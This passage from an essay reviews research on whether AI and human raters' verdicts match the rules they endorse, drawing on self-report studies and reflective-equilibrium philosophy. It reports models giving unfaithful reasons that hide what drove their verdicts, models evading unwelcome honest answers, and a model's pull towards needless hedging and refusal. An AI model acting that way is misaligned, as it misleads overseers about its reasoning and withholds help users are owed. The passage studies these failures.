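The average divergence was 0.697 for GPT-4.1 and 0.424 for Gemini. Gu and colleagues conclude that context changes GPT's internal reasoning more deeply than Gemini's, but both measures use only the models' answers. A model that gives more one-sided general answers can have a higher divergence for the same change in its choices. The researchers also tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet but excluded it because it gave neutral replies to 84% of the general questions on average.

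Some of the gap is probably noise. With ten wordings and four scenarios per question, a model that answered every prompt at random would still show an average gap of about 24 points.

The principles a model endorses are also only loosely linked to its choices. GPT-4.1 agreed that sacrificing one life to save five is acceptable, and it chose to steer a car into one person to save five. It refused to swerve when doing so would kill two people. Gu and colleagues count this refusal as a deviation because two deaths are fewer than five, but GPT-4.1 had never agreed to sacrifice two.

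In a more troubling example about dating, GPT chose the more attractive partner for "Peter" and the higher earner for "Kate". It justified its choice for Kate by citing compatibility and never mentioned gender.

*AI Revealed Preferences* objects that choices in these scenarios don't reveal preferences, because the scenarios are hypothetical. In its own experiments, models had to perform the tasks they chose. The objection matters less for a model that rates responses, because rating is the task itself and the developer may train on the ratings.

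### Letting models answer "it depends"

Claude's neutral replies suggest a wider problem with forced choices. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in the abstract and then choose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas. The researchers then correlated the value rankings from the two methods.

For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation was about 0.2 when the model had to pick a side every time. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could also answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract comparisons, because those answers removed weak preferences from the stated ranking. When models could give neutral answers in the dilemmas too, many correlations fell to around zero or below, since few decisive choices remained. Changing the answer options can therefore make the same model look consistent or inconsistent.

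Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's own stated ranking into its instructions and repeated the dilemmas. A few models made choices closer to their ranking, but many, including the Claude models, moved further from it. If a model accepts an inferred rule or proposes a better one, the developer can't assume that putting the rule in its instructions will bring its verdicts closer to the rule.

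### The reasons models give for their verdicts

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed inferred rules for model raters. The researchers had 21 models pick the better of two responses and separately decide which had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity or correctness. They then used a regression to estimate how much each attribute counted in a model's verdicts.

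Weights estimated from separate halves of a model's verdicts agreed closely, with a reliability of 0.91 to 0.99, whereas those estimated from two halves of a PRISM participant's conversations were almost unrelated. Models can judge tens of thousands of pairs, so a rule inferred from their verdicts is much less likely to be a statistical accident. Gemma 3 27B gave empathy more weight than correctness, and a developer could show it that result and ask whether answers should be judged that way.

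Models' written reasons would not have been enough to find such rules. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) added false labels to pairs of answers, for example dating one to 1950 and the other to 2025, and then swapped the labels. On factual questions, GPT-4o picked the first answer 30 percentage points more often when it had the newer date, but never mentioned dates in its reasons. For Claude 3 Haiku judging creative writing, the difference was 71 points, and it never mentioned dates either. Gemma 3 mentioned the dates in 46% of its reasons on the factual questions, but its choices still shifted by 37 points.

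These are older models, and the researchers asked only for a brief justification, so leaving something out of the answer does not amount to denying it.

In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had language models choose between two options, such as drugs rated low, medium or high on efficacy, safety and two other attributes, and name the attribute that mattered most. A regression fitted to earlier choices predicted 80.4% of new ones. The attribute the language model named matched the one with the largest estimated effect 61.0% of the time.

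That is less impressive than it sounds, because often only one or two attributes favoured the chosen option. A model that named one of these at random would match roughly half the time, given how Freedman and Toni built the problems. Many mismatches also occurred when the top two attributes were nearly equal. In those cases, 42% of the named attributes disagreed with the regression, compared with 11% when one attribute clearly dominated.

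When the regression and a model's own answer disagree, the regression could be the one that is wrong, as Rakow pointed out about studies of people. Freedman and Toni therefore took 314 cases of disagreement and removed one attribute at a time. Removing the attribute the regression identified changed the choice in 59% of cases, and removing the one the model had named changed it in 36%. The models' answers were somewhat informative, but the regression better predicted what would change a decision.

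Models do worse when they have to state exact weights. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, gave models medical cases and asked for the probability p that the patient had a disease. Separately, the models could diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer. The expected costs are

diagnose: (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

rule out: p × cost of a missed disease

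defer: cost of deferring

If a missed disease is weighted nine times as heavily as a false alarm, diagnosing is better than ruling out whenever the probability of disease, p, is above 10%. The researchers estimated the weights that best explained each model's decisions and also asked the model what weights it would use.

| Model | Decisions matching the costs it reported | Decisions matching the estimated costs |
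|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% |

The estimated costs had some advantage because they were inferred from the same decisions they were tested against, but that can't plausibly explain most of the gap for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Random picks among the three options would have matched a third of its decisions, more than its own account did. Compared with what their decisions implied, all the models overstated how much worse a missed disease is than a false alarm. Like the doctors whose stated policies resembled one another, they may have been describing how a careful clinician ought to decide.

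### Training in a preference and asking about it

A model may describe its preferences correctly by guessing that they are typical. To rule this out, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (*Self-Interpretability*, 2025) gave models preferences they could not guess. They invented 100 decision-makers, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat, and gave each five random weights from −100 to +100, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. They then trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing them the weights.

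The models learned the preferences well. The weights estimated from their new choices correlated with the hidden weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. In separate conversations, where they couldn't look back at any choices, the models reported how heavily they weighed each attribute.

| Correlation between reported weights and weights in use | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, before learning the preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
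| After learning the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on correct reports about other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The further training also improved the models' reports about preferences the researchers had not instilled. For new characters, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o-mini. Plunkett and colleagues note that the best result they know of for people is about 0.80.

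A correlation of 0.54 means that the reports account for less than a third of the variation in the weights. Plunkett and colleagues also don't claim that the models introspected. Training them to choose as Macbeth would may also have taught them to describe his preferences, without any introspection. The same doubt applies to the experiment by Betley and colleagues that they built on, in which models trained on risky choices later described themselves as risk-seeking.

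Other researchers have tested whether models have information about themselves that an outsider lacks. In *Looking Inward* (2024), models trained to predict their own behaviour did so more accurately than other models trained on the same data. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) found a similar advantage without special training. Its benchmark tasks include having a model predict, without reasoning first, a particular word in its coming answer or its eventual choice in an ethical dilemma. Models generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021), though the best score on the word task was only 60.4%.

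On the dilemmas, GPT-5.2's predictions were closer than its quick answers to the choices it made after long reasoning. This could reflect self-knowledge, or the request to predict may have made the model consider the dilemma more carefully. Naphade and colleagues found some support for the second explanation in a smaller model, whose attention spread more widely over the text when it was predicting. Predicting a verdict also doesn't require knowing the reason for it. A model could correctly predict that it will pick the longer answer and still be wrong about whether length was the reason.

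### What a model's approval could mean

If GPT-4o correctly reports that its Macbeth likes low ceilings, it has recognised a preference without approving of it. There would be little to approve of, since the weight came from a random draw. These experiments therefore show that a model can pass part of a recognition test, but they can't show whether its approval has any value.

A model's approval is hard to interpret because developers train models on what to approve of. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) wrote *Claude's Constitution* to set out the values Anthropic wants Claude to have. The document plays a central role in Claude's training, and they hope Claude will agree with its reasoning. An unofficial guide, also called *Claude's Constitution*, reports that the Claude models asked about the document all endorsed honesty. We would expect that answer if the training worked, whether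 or not the models favor honest responses when they act as raters.

*AI Revealed Preferences* found that all 20 models tended to avoid questions when the person asking would not welcome an honest answer. A model can do this without lying, so a developer who asked only whether it valued honesty would miss the habit.

People's principles also come from training, in the form of upbringing, but the developer who asks for a model's approval is usually the one who trained it, so agreement mostly confirms that the training worked. Disagreement is more informative. According to the unofficial guide, Claude Mythos Preview described a pull towards hedging and refusal and agreed with the constitution that this is often a failure. A developer could check whether the model's verdicts favour hedged answers and send the suspect labels to people for review.

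Plunkett and colleagues' method could help show where approval comes from. A developer could train one copy of a model to reward length and another to penalise it, using only verdicts, then ask both whether length should count. If each copy approved of its own habit, approval would merely follow the verdicts. If both said that length should not count, that view would probably come from earlier training. Neither result would show whether length should count.

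### Whose endorsement matters

A human rater's view matters partly because the rater resembles the people who will use the system. A model rater is used to apply a standard on someone else's behalf and isn't affected by the answers. If its rule is bad, the developer is responsible for using it, and users bear the consequences.

Askell and colleagues take a similar position on correction. They want Claude's agreement, but they also want people to be able to correct Claude even when it is confident in its reasoning, because imperfect training could leave it with mistaken views. A model might sincerely endorse mistaken values, so its endorsement can't be the safeguard against them.

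Developers can also change a model rater's priorities without its consent and without retraining it. Cao and colleagues kept each model's judgments of the 87 attributes and fitted new weights to labels from outside the model. Average agreement with those labels on held-out pairs rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, with gains for all 21 models. But the standard behind the outside labels varies by dataset. Longer answers tended to win in Nectar and lose in PPE Best-of-K. Someone has to choose which standard to use, and a developer might choose differently from its users.

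*AI Revealed Preferences* raises the possibility that models' preferences matter for their own sake, as a question of AI welfare. If they do, a model's objection to a tedious rating task might be a reason to give it other work, but it would not be a reason to make medical answers longer.

In the medical cases, patients and doctors have the strongest claim to decide how much worse a missed disease is than a false alarm. The developer would still have to check that the model applied that decision. When Yamin and colleagues told models how heavily to weigh each kind of error, the weights implied by GPT-5's decisions moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning effort and 25% with minimal reasoning effort.

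## Reflective equilibrium as a standard

When a rater's labels conflict with the rater's principles, a developer who sides with either assumes that it was right from the start. Moral philosophers commonly avoid this assumption by adjusting principles and judgments about cases to each other until the two cohere, a state they call reflective equilibrium. A rule that a rater still accepted after that process would seem to be a better basis for training than one the rater had approved when first shown it.

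### From rules of logic to principles of justice

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described reflective equilibrium, without naming it, in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), where he asked what justifies a rule of reasoning. Stich and Nisbett quote his answer in *Justification and the Psychology of Human Reasoning* (1980). People drop a rule if it leads to an inference they are unwilling to accept, and reject an inference if it breaks a rule they are unwilling to change. Goodman admitted that this looks circular, but he thought agreement between rules and inferences was the only justification either needed.

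John Rawls brought the method into ethics and gave it its name. In a 1951 paper, *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, he proposed finding principles that would reproduce competent people's judgments case by case. He called such a set of principles an explication, and it closely resembles an inferred rule. An explication has to be in ordinary language, and the fewer principles it needs, the better. It makes no claim about what caused the judgments. A rater who says "I never thought about length" is therefore objecting to a claim about what caused the labels, and might still accept or reject the rule itself.

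When a principle conflicts with a judgment, either can be revised. People often blame others for faults of character while also holding that nobody deserves blame for a trait they couldn't have chosen to lack. Rawls observed that when someone points out the conflict, they frequently withdraw the blame and keep the principle. In other cases, people revise the principle. Majority rule seems fair, but it could let a majority suppress someone's religion. Rawls kept the judgment that freedom of conscience is inviolable and limited what majorities may decide, an example used in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (Brophy, 2025).

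How much a person changes their views depends on what they consider. In narrow reflective equilibrium, they match principles to their existing judgments and revise a few judgments that don't fit. In an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, Norman Daniels compares this to working out the grammar of someone's speech, which describes how they talk without showing that they should talk that way. In wide reflective equilibrium, they also consider rival principles, the arguments for them and relevant knowledge from other fields.

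Daniels developed the wide version in a 1979 paper, *Wide reflective equilibrium and theory acceptance in ethics*. He described it as coherence among considered judgments, principles and background theories, and he wanted the theories to have some support independent of those judgments. A developer might defend the rule "prefer the longer answer" with a theory that longer answers are more helpful. If the only evidence for the theory is that raters pick longer answers, it gives the rule no support beyond the labels. A study of how well users complete their tasks would provide independent evidence.

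### Which labels would count

In the revised edition of his 1971 book *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) starts from considered judgments. These exclude judgments that people make with hesitation, while upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer. The conditions he listed in 1951 were stricter, and few labels would meet all of them.

| Condition from 1951 | Labels that would fail it |
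|---|---|
| The judge has nothing to gain or lose by the decision | Labels from raters who could lose work for giving the "wrong" answer |
| The case is real and of a familiar kind | Labels on invented or exotic requests |
| The judge has looked carefully into the facts | Labels from raters with no time to check the answers |
| The judge feels certain | Labels on close calls |
| The same judge, and other competent judges, would decide similar cases the same way | Labels that would change on another day or with another rater |
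| The judge isn't consciously applying a principle | Labels from raters following written guidelines |

Rawls included the last condition to avoid circularity. Developers want raters to follow guidelines, but if raters pick the more truthful answer because the guidelines require it, their picks can't show that truthfulness is the right standard. The same problem arises with the WeBuildAI volunteer who wrote a rule and then answered new pairs with it in mind.

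Haste is harder to identify than the table suggests. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), raters took a median of 1.92 minutes to compare outputs and 4.73 minutes to score them against a list of criteria. The quicker comparisons were better at detecting which output the researchers had designed to be of higher quality, with raters picking it 66.9% of the time. The researchers estimate that about two thirds of this advantage over guessing was associated with length. Discarding all labels made in less than some set time would therefore be a crude filter, because quick labels can contain real information about quality even when length may have influenced them.

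Some philosophers object to filtering at all. Joseph Raz argued that although a judgment held with little confidence will probably be dropped during reflection, that is no reason to discard it beforehand. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Reflective Equilibrium*, gives the example of a person with firm far-right views who is only faintly drawn to equality. A confidence filter would remove this person's egalitarian judgments, which might have corrected the rest. Similarly, a rater's hesitant labels could include the few in which they suspected that a fluent answer was wrong.

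*What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* (2007), a Harvard course handout, suggests keeping the doubtful judgments and treating the reasons for distrusting them as background theories, which are also open to revision. This seems better for labels. A developer could record the time spent and the rater's confidence, and let the rater weigh both when reconsidering. The developer would have to do this for every label, including the convenient ones. The invented rater also had no fact-check for the 54 picks that were both longer and more accurate.

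### What a single verdict leaves out

The handout also describes the narrow method as a series of steps. A person collects judgments, filters them and proposes principles that account for them. Whenever a judgment and a principle conflict, the person revises one of them, until no conflicts remain. A rater who says yes or no to an inferred rule has taken only one of these steps.

Suppose the invented rater rejects "prefer the longer" and then sees fact-checks for the 26 pairs in which they picked the longer, less accurate answer. They reverse 18 of those labels, explaining that they had no time to check the facts. They keep the other eight because the errors were trivial and the longer answers covered much more of the request. So they write a new rule, "prefer the more accurate answer, unless the other covers much more and has only trivial errors".

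If the exception applies to no other pairs, this rule fits 94 of the revised labels. The other six come from easy pairs in which the rater picked a shorter, less accurate answer, and on a second look the rater calls those choices slips. The developer then shows the rater a new pair that the rule doesn't cover, in which a padded answer and a short one are equally accurate and complete. The rater picks the short one and adds a clause about padding to the rule. The developer could not have learned any of this from a "yes" or "no" to the original rule.

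However, the rater's new rule fits only 76 of the original 100 labels (54 + 14 + 8), while the rule they rejected, "prefer the longer", fits 80. Rawls would reject this comparison because, in his view, the best account of someone's sense of justice matches the judgments they hold after weighing the alternatives. But if a rater may reverse any label that doesn't fit, almost any rule can reach 100%.

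Rawls offers some protection against raters changing their judgments just to fit a rule. He thought people were especially likely to revise a judgment when they could explain what had gone wrong with it, and in 1951 he called such an explanation desirable but not essential. For labels, it should probably be essential. If a rater explains, "I had no time to check", a developer can test that by giving the rater more time. Citing the rule isn't enough, since some participants in the economics experiments changed their choices to fit rules that were designed to be absurd. *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, the 1951 paper, also requires a principle to settle new and difficult cases in ways that people accept after discussion. Held-out accuracy is therefore still useful if the rater made the held-out labels with enough time and the relevant facts.

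Accepting a rule needn't end the process either. The handout quotes Rawls's remark in the 1971 edition that people may want to change their judgments once they see the principles behind them, even if the principles fit those judgments perfectly. A rater might recognise "prefers longer answers" as an exact description of their labels and decide for that reason to judge differently.

### Settling on a bad rule

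Stich and Nisbett argue that people can reach equilibrium on rules that are plainly wrong. Many gamblers believe that a number becomes more likely the longer it fails to come up. They bet accordingly, and there is little reason to think they would reject the rule if someone stated it. Henry Coppée, a philosophy professor, endorsed it in a logic textbook in 1874. On Goodman's account, both the rule and the bets that follow it would be justified.

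In another of their examples, which is closer to what a rater does, 581 of 664 treated patients recover, and so do 287 of 328 untreated patients. The recovery rate is 87.5% in both groups, so the figures give no reason to think the treatment works. Many people shown data like this conclude that it does, because so many treated patients recovered.

The invented rater could make the same mistake about length. Of the 80 longer answers they picked, 54 were the more accurate ones, as were 14 of the 20 shorter answers, a slightly higher share. The rater therefore found the more accurate answer 68 times, while always picking the longer one would have found it 60 times. A rater who looked only at the 54 successes might conclude that length is a good guide and sincerely endorse a rule that was worse than their own judgment.

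Stich and Nisbett admit that some of their evidence is anecdotal. Their evidence that people reason badly is stronger than their evidence that people endorse the bad rules.

One reply is that these gamblers haven't reflected enough. Stich and Nisbett found that asking people whether past throws of the dice affect future ones often leads them to give up the fallacy. Daniels similarly suggests a wide equilibrium, which includes the standards logicians have developed. But Stich and Nisbett also led a few people to doubt the correct view by arguing that a fair coin must produce extra tails to balance a run of heads, though they stopped before converting anyone. They argue that, with suitable guidance, people could come to accept many rules, both good and bad.

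This is a serious problem for developers, because they would choose the arguments and examples that raters see. A developer who wants short answers, which cost less to produce, could show raters 20 examples of padding and none of a helpful long explanation. The raters might then sincerely endorse a coherent rule that came mostly from the developer.

Stich and Nisbett considered letting experts' equilibrium decide which rules are justified. They rejected this because anyone who disagreed with the experts would then be contradicting themselves, when they might only be wrong. They concluded that calling a rule justified means it fits the considered practice of whichever people the speaker thinks appropriate. For labels, the appropriate people could vary with the question. Doctors are better placed than most raters to decide how to judge a medical answer's accuracy, but a patient may be the better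 judge of whether it was clear.

### Tidying up prejudice

The utilitarian philosopher Richard Brandt objected that making beliefs coherent doesn't make them credible, since a coherent set of beliefs could still be fiction. Peter Singer gave another reason for distrust. People are more reluctant to push someone off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley than to divert the trolley towards one person, though both acts kill one person to save several. Singer attributes the difference to emotional responses that evolved when people could only kill at close range, and he sees no reason for ethics to respect it.

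A rater might mark down answers written in a regional dialect. If a program infers the rule "prefers standard English" and the rater endorses it, the labels and the rule agree. Narrow equilibrium therefore leaves the prejudice unchanged, and the rater's approval only makes it look more respectable. Wide equilibrium would require the rater to consider other things too, such as evidence that readers understand the dialect perfectly well. That might change the rater's mind, but the method doesn't guarantee it, because someone can hear every argument and still keep an unreasonable view.

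Daniels replies that Brandt's alternative has the same weakness. Brandt wanted to base moral principles on desires that people had corrected using facts and logic alone. But upbringing and society shape desires as much as they shape moral judgments, so nobody can start from something free of their influence. Daniels thinks it is better to expose the judgments to criticism openly. That is a fair reply to Brandt, but it gives us no reason to trust a particular rater's judgments.

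Reflection may not remove even biases that people would disown. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2015 study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman in which the order and framing of moral dilemmas affected professional philosophers' judgments. Neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. Defenders of wide equilibrium can treat this finding as another background theory and compensate for it. A developer collecting labels can easily do this by showing each pair in both orders, but that procedure corrects the bias with little help from the rater's reflection.

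Singer complained that absorbing every criticism in this way leaves the method close to vacuous, since "consider all the relevant arguments" is hardly a method. T. M. Scanlon, who defends the method, largely accepts the charge, but replies that it still forbids declaring in advance that one class of considered judgments is beyond revision or doesn't count. A developer who followed it couldn't treat labels as data that no principle can overturn, or a list of principles as fixed whatever raters say about cases. But the method wouldn't tell the developer which of the two to change when they conflict. It would also be extremely demanding. Rawls doubted that anyone could consider every possible theory of justice and settled for comparing a few familiar ones, and a paid rater with a queue of answers will consider far less.

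### Two raters, two equilibria

Rawls accepted that people who start from different judgments may end up with different principles, even if they all reflect carefully. He added that the course of reflection might also affect where one person ends up, but he declined to speculate further. A rater might therefore reach a different result depending on whether they see the fact-checks before or after the inferred rule.

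Widening the equilibrium doesn't solve this problem and could make it worse, since people can disagree about the background theories too. Scanlon suggests that two people who disagree should trace where their reasoning diverged, and one of them may find a mistake. If neither does, both views may be equally justified. He sees this as pluralism, which doesn't make justification merely relative to each person.

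Philosophers can accept that people reach different equilibria, but a standard reward model has to give each answer one score. Suppose two raters have each reached equilibrium. Between otherwise equal answers, the first picks the longer one 90% of the time because they value thoroughness, and the second picks it 10% of the time because they value brevity. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to each rater's labels separately gives length +2.20 points for the first and −2.20 for the second. If the developer pools equal numbers of their labels, the longer answer wins half the time, so length gets zero points, even though neither rater endorses indifference to length.

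In his later work, Rawls sought an overlapping consensus, a set of political principles that people with different moral or religious outlooks could each accept for their own reasons. He no longer expected everyone to reach the same wide equilibrium. The two raters might likewise agree, for different reasons, that a false answer must never be rated above a true one because of its length. A developer could then train on that principle for everyone and leave length to each user's preference.

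Some philosophers have tried to include the public more directly. Baderin proposes that philosophers take the public's judgments about particular cases but construct the principles themselves. Developers who use rule-extraction software do something similar, since raters supply the judgments and the developer decides what to do with the resulting rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, under this arrangement, the people who made the judgments never adjust them in light of the principles. Any resulting equilibrium is therefore the philosopher's or the developer's.

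### Proposals for training AI systems

In 2004, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a similar idea, coherent extrapolated volition, under which, roughly, an advanced AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024) presents this as an extension of reflective equilibrium, but notes that neither idea is very precisely defined.

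Brophy argues that developers of language models already follow part of the method when they collect people's judgments, filter them, propose principles and test the results, but that revision in both directions is missing. In constitutional AI, the model revises its answers to fit the constitution, but difficult answers don't lead to changes in the constitution during training. Brophy would give principles a lot of weight while keeping them open to revision. People can already rewrite a constitution between models, as Anthropic has done for Claude, but his proposal would make such revision a regular part of alignment. *Unpacking the Ethical Value Alignment in Big Models* (2023) made a related proposal called Equilibrium Alignment, in which principles and judgments about cases constrain each other. Both proposals argue for a design without providing evidence that models trained this way behave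 better.

*The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI* (2026) warns against equating training a model until its score stops rising with reaching reflective equilibrium. An optimiser searches for the best solution to an objective someone has already specified, whereas a person seeking equilibrium can decide that the objective was wrong. A reward model that has converged on "longer is better" fits its labels well, but nobody has reconsidered the labels or the rule.

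Researchers have tested narrower versions of the idea. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) treats reflective equilibrium as a possible end point of making a language model's outputs more coherent, and links greater coherence to greater accuracy and truthfulness in theory and in experiments. This partly answers Brandt's worry about coherent fictions, at least for questions whose answers can be checked. It is weaker evidence about values, where there are usually no known correct answers to check against.

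*Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) reports a method for training models to reason about whether their answers follow principles supplied at the time of use. On principles held out of training, the trained models won 82.5–94.7% of comparisons against models that simply had the principles in their instructions, and 66.8–86.9% against models prompted to reflect on the principles, across the five models tested. These are large gains in following principles, but the model revises only its answers and keeps the principles fixed. The method also uses no human labels, so no rater's judgment about a case could count against a principle during training.

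## Whether training should follow labels, endorsed rules or both

Few developers could take every rater through a long process of reflection, but they still have to choose what to train on. If a rater tends to choose longer answers but says length should not count, the developer can follow the labels, the stated rule or some mixture. The choice depends partly on why the developer wanted the rater's judgment.

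### What the rater is there to do

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for raters:

- **Extension:** raters apply the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide.
- **Evidence:** raters help establish a fact, such as whether a dose is correct, or a community's view, such as whether most people would find a joke offensive.
- **Authority:** the raters' decision gives the developer a reason to act whether or not it is correct, much as a legislature's vote does.

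Coyne doesn't discuss raters who reject the rule behind their own labels, but the roles have fairly clear implications for them.

Under extension, the rater's approval matters only as evidence of whether the designers would endorse the rule. Coyne classifies InstructGPT as extension because OpenAI wrote that it was aligning the model to its researchers' preferences and chose contractors partly for agreeing with them. If those researchers also thought length should not count, a contractor's objection to a rule favoring long answers would be a useful sign that the labels had drifted from what the researchers wanted. If the researchers liked long answers, they could ignore the objection.

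When raters' labels serve as evidence about a fact, the developer should trust those labels less if the raters reject the rule inferred from them. But the raters' opinion of the rule doesn't settle what the fact is, so a fact-check would help more than asking them another question.

Evidence about a community's views is harder to interpret, because annotators' labels and their rejection of the inferred rule both count as evidence. The labels suggest what people pick when they compare two answers, while rejecting the rule suggests what they would defend. A developer who wants to follow "community standards" has to decide whether the phrase refers to what people pick or what they would defend.

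Raters' rejection of a rule carries the most weight when they have authority, though Coyne thinks a lone rater has none. A representative group might have some if the developer grants it. Suppose most of such a group rejects "prefer the longer". Their labels were decisions too, but they may not have known they were voting for a policy of long answers. Coyne notes that a developer can word the task to make its consequences plain, for example by asking whether the system should be able to produce an output. If the developer didn't do this, the group's vote on the rule seems better informed than its labels.

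Unclear instructions can also make a rater's labels seem to conflict with the rules they endorse when there is no real conflict. InstructGPT's contractors had to check that outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless, but Coyne points out that these criteria don't specify whose standard to use. A rater could label according to a guess about company policy, then reject the inferred rule because they personally disagree with it, without being inconsistent.

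### What labels record besides preferences

The case for endorsed rules starts from the fact that people often do things they don't want to do. Kleinberg et al. (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, imagine a "smart" pantry that learns what to order by tracking what its owner eats. The owner can't resist Doritos, so they used to buy only small bags. The pantry detects that the bags get eaten and orders larger ones, which makes the owner worse off even though the pantry predicted their eating very well.

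Kleinberg et al. call this an inversion problem, because the developer has to work backwards from behaviour to the mental state behind it. More data of the same kind won't solve it. Baseball umpires, for example, call strikes in a rough oval, although the rule book defines a rectangle. A robot umpire trained on their calls would learn the oval, and training it on more calls would only help it learn the oval more precisely.

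The umpires are an unusually good case for following the rule because the rule book defines a strike, whereas nobody has written an equivalent definition of a good answer. Kleinberg et al. also discuss radiologists, who are more like raters. Radiologists' errors may be as much as 25% more common at the end of a shift, and a program trained on their diagnoses also learns from those made when they were tired.

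*Automating Automaticity* tested whether hurried choices produce worse algorithms. Participants chose four films from a list of recommendations. The researchers randomly assigned each recommendation a stranger's name that suggested a race and gender. They gave some participants five minutes and a clock that counted down in milliseconds. They gave others 15 minutes and told them this was plenty.

In the first experiment, with 981 people, rushed participants were 3.1 percentage points more likely to pick a film if the name of the person recommending it suggested someone of their own group. For unhurried participants, the difference was 1.4 points. The researchers then trained one recommender on the rushed choices and another on the unhurried ones, and tested both on the same held-out people. The recommender trained on rushed choices ranked own-group recommendations 2.7 places higher than the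 rest, and the other ranked them about one place higher.

A second experiment, with 753 white men, found no reliable preference for own-group names, whether or not the men were rushed. But the recommender trained on rushed choices favoured own-group names by 3.3 places, compared with 1.9 for the one trained on unrushed choices. The researchers explain that an algorithm averages over many choices, which can make a small bias easier to detect, and that ranking can magnify the bias. Only the first experiment provides evidence that hurrying changed people's own choices.

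The researchers also looked at Facebook, where 662 American users rated how much they wanted to see the posts in their News Feed. Among posts that users wanted to see equally, the feed ranked those by friends of their own race 1.19 places higher. An audit of 200 users in India found a similar gap between Hindus and Muslims. Facebook's friend suggestions had no detectable gap in either country, and users say they think more carefully about adding a friend than about reacting to a post. But the two systems differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments.

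For 104 of the American users, the researchers also recorded reactions and comments. Own-group friends wrote 44.7% of the ten posts these users most wanted to see, 50.5% of the first ten they were shown, and 59.9% of the last ten they had responded to. A system trained only on the responses would have learned from the set most skewed toward own-group friends.

Following what people say they want can also leave them more satisfied. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues gave 6,488 people recommendations based on either their actual or ideal preferences (*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, 2023). Those in the ideal group clicked somewhat less but felt better off and were more likely to think their time was well spent.

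Kleinberg et al. note, however, that automatic responses can be better than deliberate ones when people have had a lot of practice in a predictable setting. An experienced rater may sense that an answer is evasive before they can explain why.

### What rules leave out

One argument for training on labels is that people describe their preferences badly. The lottery participants' written instructions predicted their choices less accurately than 13 of their earlier choices did. But even when a rule is stated well, people apply it differently depending on what they think their task is.

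Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, invented four simple codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet code for a block of flats and guidelines for online comments. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. One group of participants saw the code and judged whether an item broke it. Another group never saw the code and only said whether each feature was present. The researchers counted an item as a violation if this second group found any of the three features. There were 2,000 items for each code, and 20 people from each group judged each item.

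The second procedure produced more violations than the first in all four settings, although the two should give the same answer. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and between 15 and 20 for meals and pets. Telling the second group what the judgments were about, such as clothes for an office or school, didn't remove the gap.

Balagopalan and colleagues then trained models on each set of labels and tested how well they predicted people's direct verdicts. Models trained on the factual labels were less accurate and predicted too many violations. The drop in accuracy was about what the researchers would have caused by corrupting 20–40% of the training labels. The test favours models trained on direct verdicts, but those verdicts are what such a system is supposed to reproduce.

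The researchers suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge a violation, because a wrong verdict could harm someone. Raters may feel less need to be lenient towards an AI response. Still, a rater who endorses "padding makes an answer worse" might not accept the new labels if software measures padding and reverses their choices on that basis. It would be safer to ask the rater which answers break the rule.

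Rules also conflict. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) took 21 principles from a project that had gathered public input, and used GPT-4o to decide which of two responses each principle favoured. In 15–20% of pairs from two safety datasets, at least two principles favoured different responses. In some of the others, no principle favoured either response. Someone has to use discretion in all these cases, even if everyone endorses every principle.

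Buyl and colleagues measure how raters use that discretion by calculating how often their labels favor one principle when it conflicts with another. The invented rater favored accuracy over length in 14 of the 40 cases where the two conflicted, or 35%. Many people would endorse both "be accurate" and "be thorough", but few could say how often one should take priority over the other. Labels contain that information, whether or not the rater would approve of it.

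Buyl and colleagues also found that when none of the principles disagreed with each other, human labels still went against them in 28.9% of cases in the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and 14.4% in the other dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF. They call these labels arbitrary, which seems too strong. The HH-RLHF raters weren't working from these principles, and GPT-4o may have misapplied some of them. Some of the labels are probably careless, while others may reflect something about the case that none of the 21 principles covers.

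Buyl and colleagues point out that judges, like raters, must weigh principles against each other. But judges usually explain their decisions, and later courts can review them. A rater records only a choice, so nobody can tell whether a departure from a rule was deliberate or a mistake.

### Rankings and criteria at OpenAI

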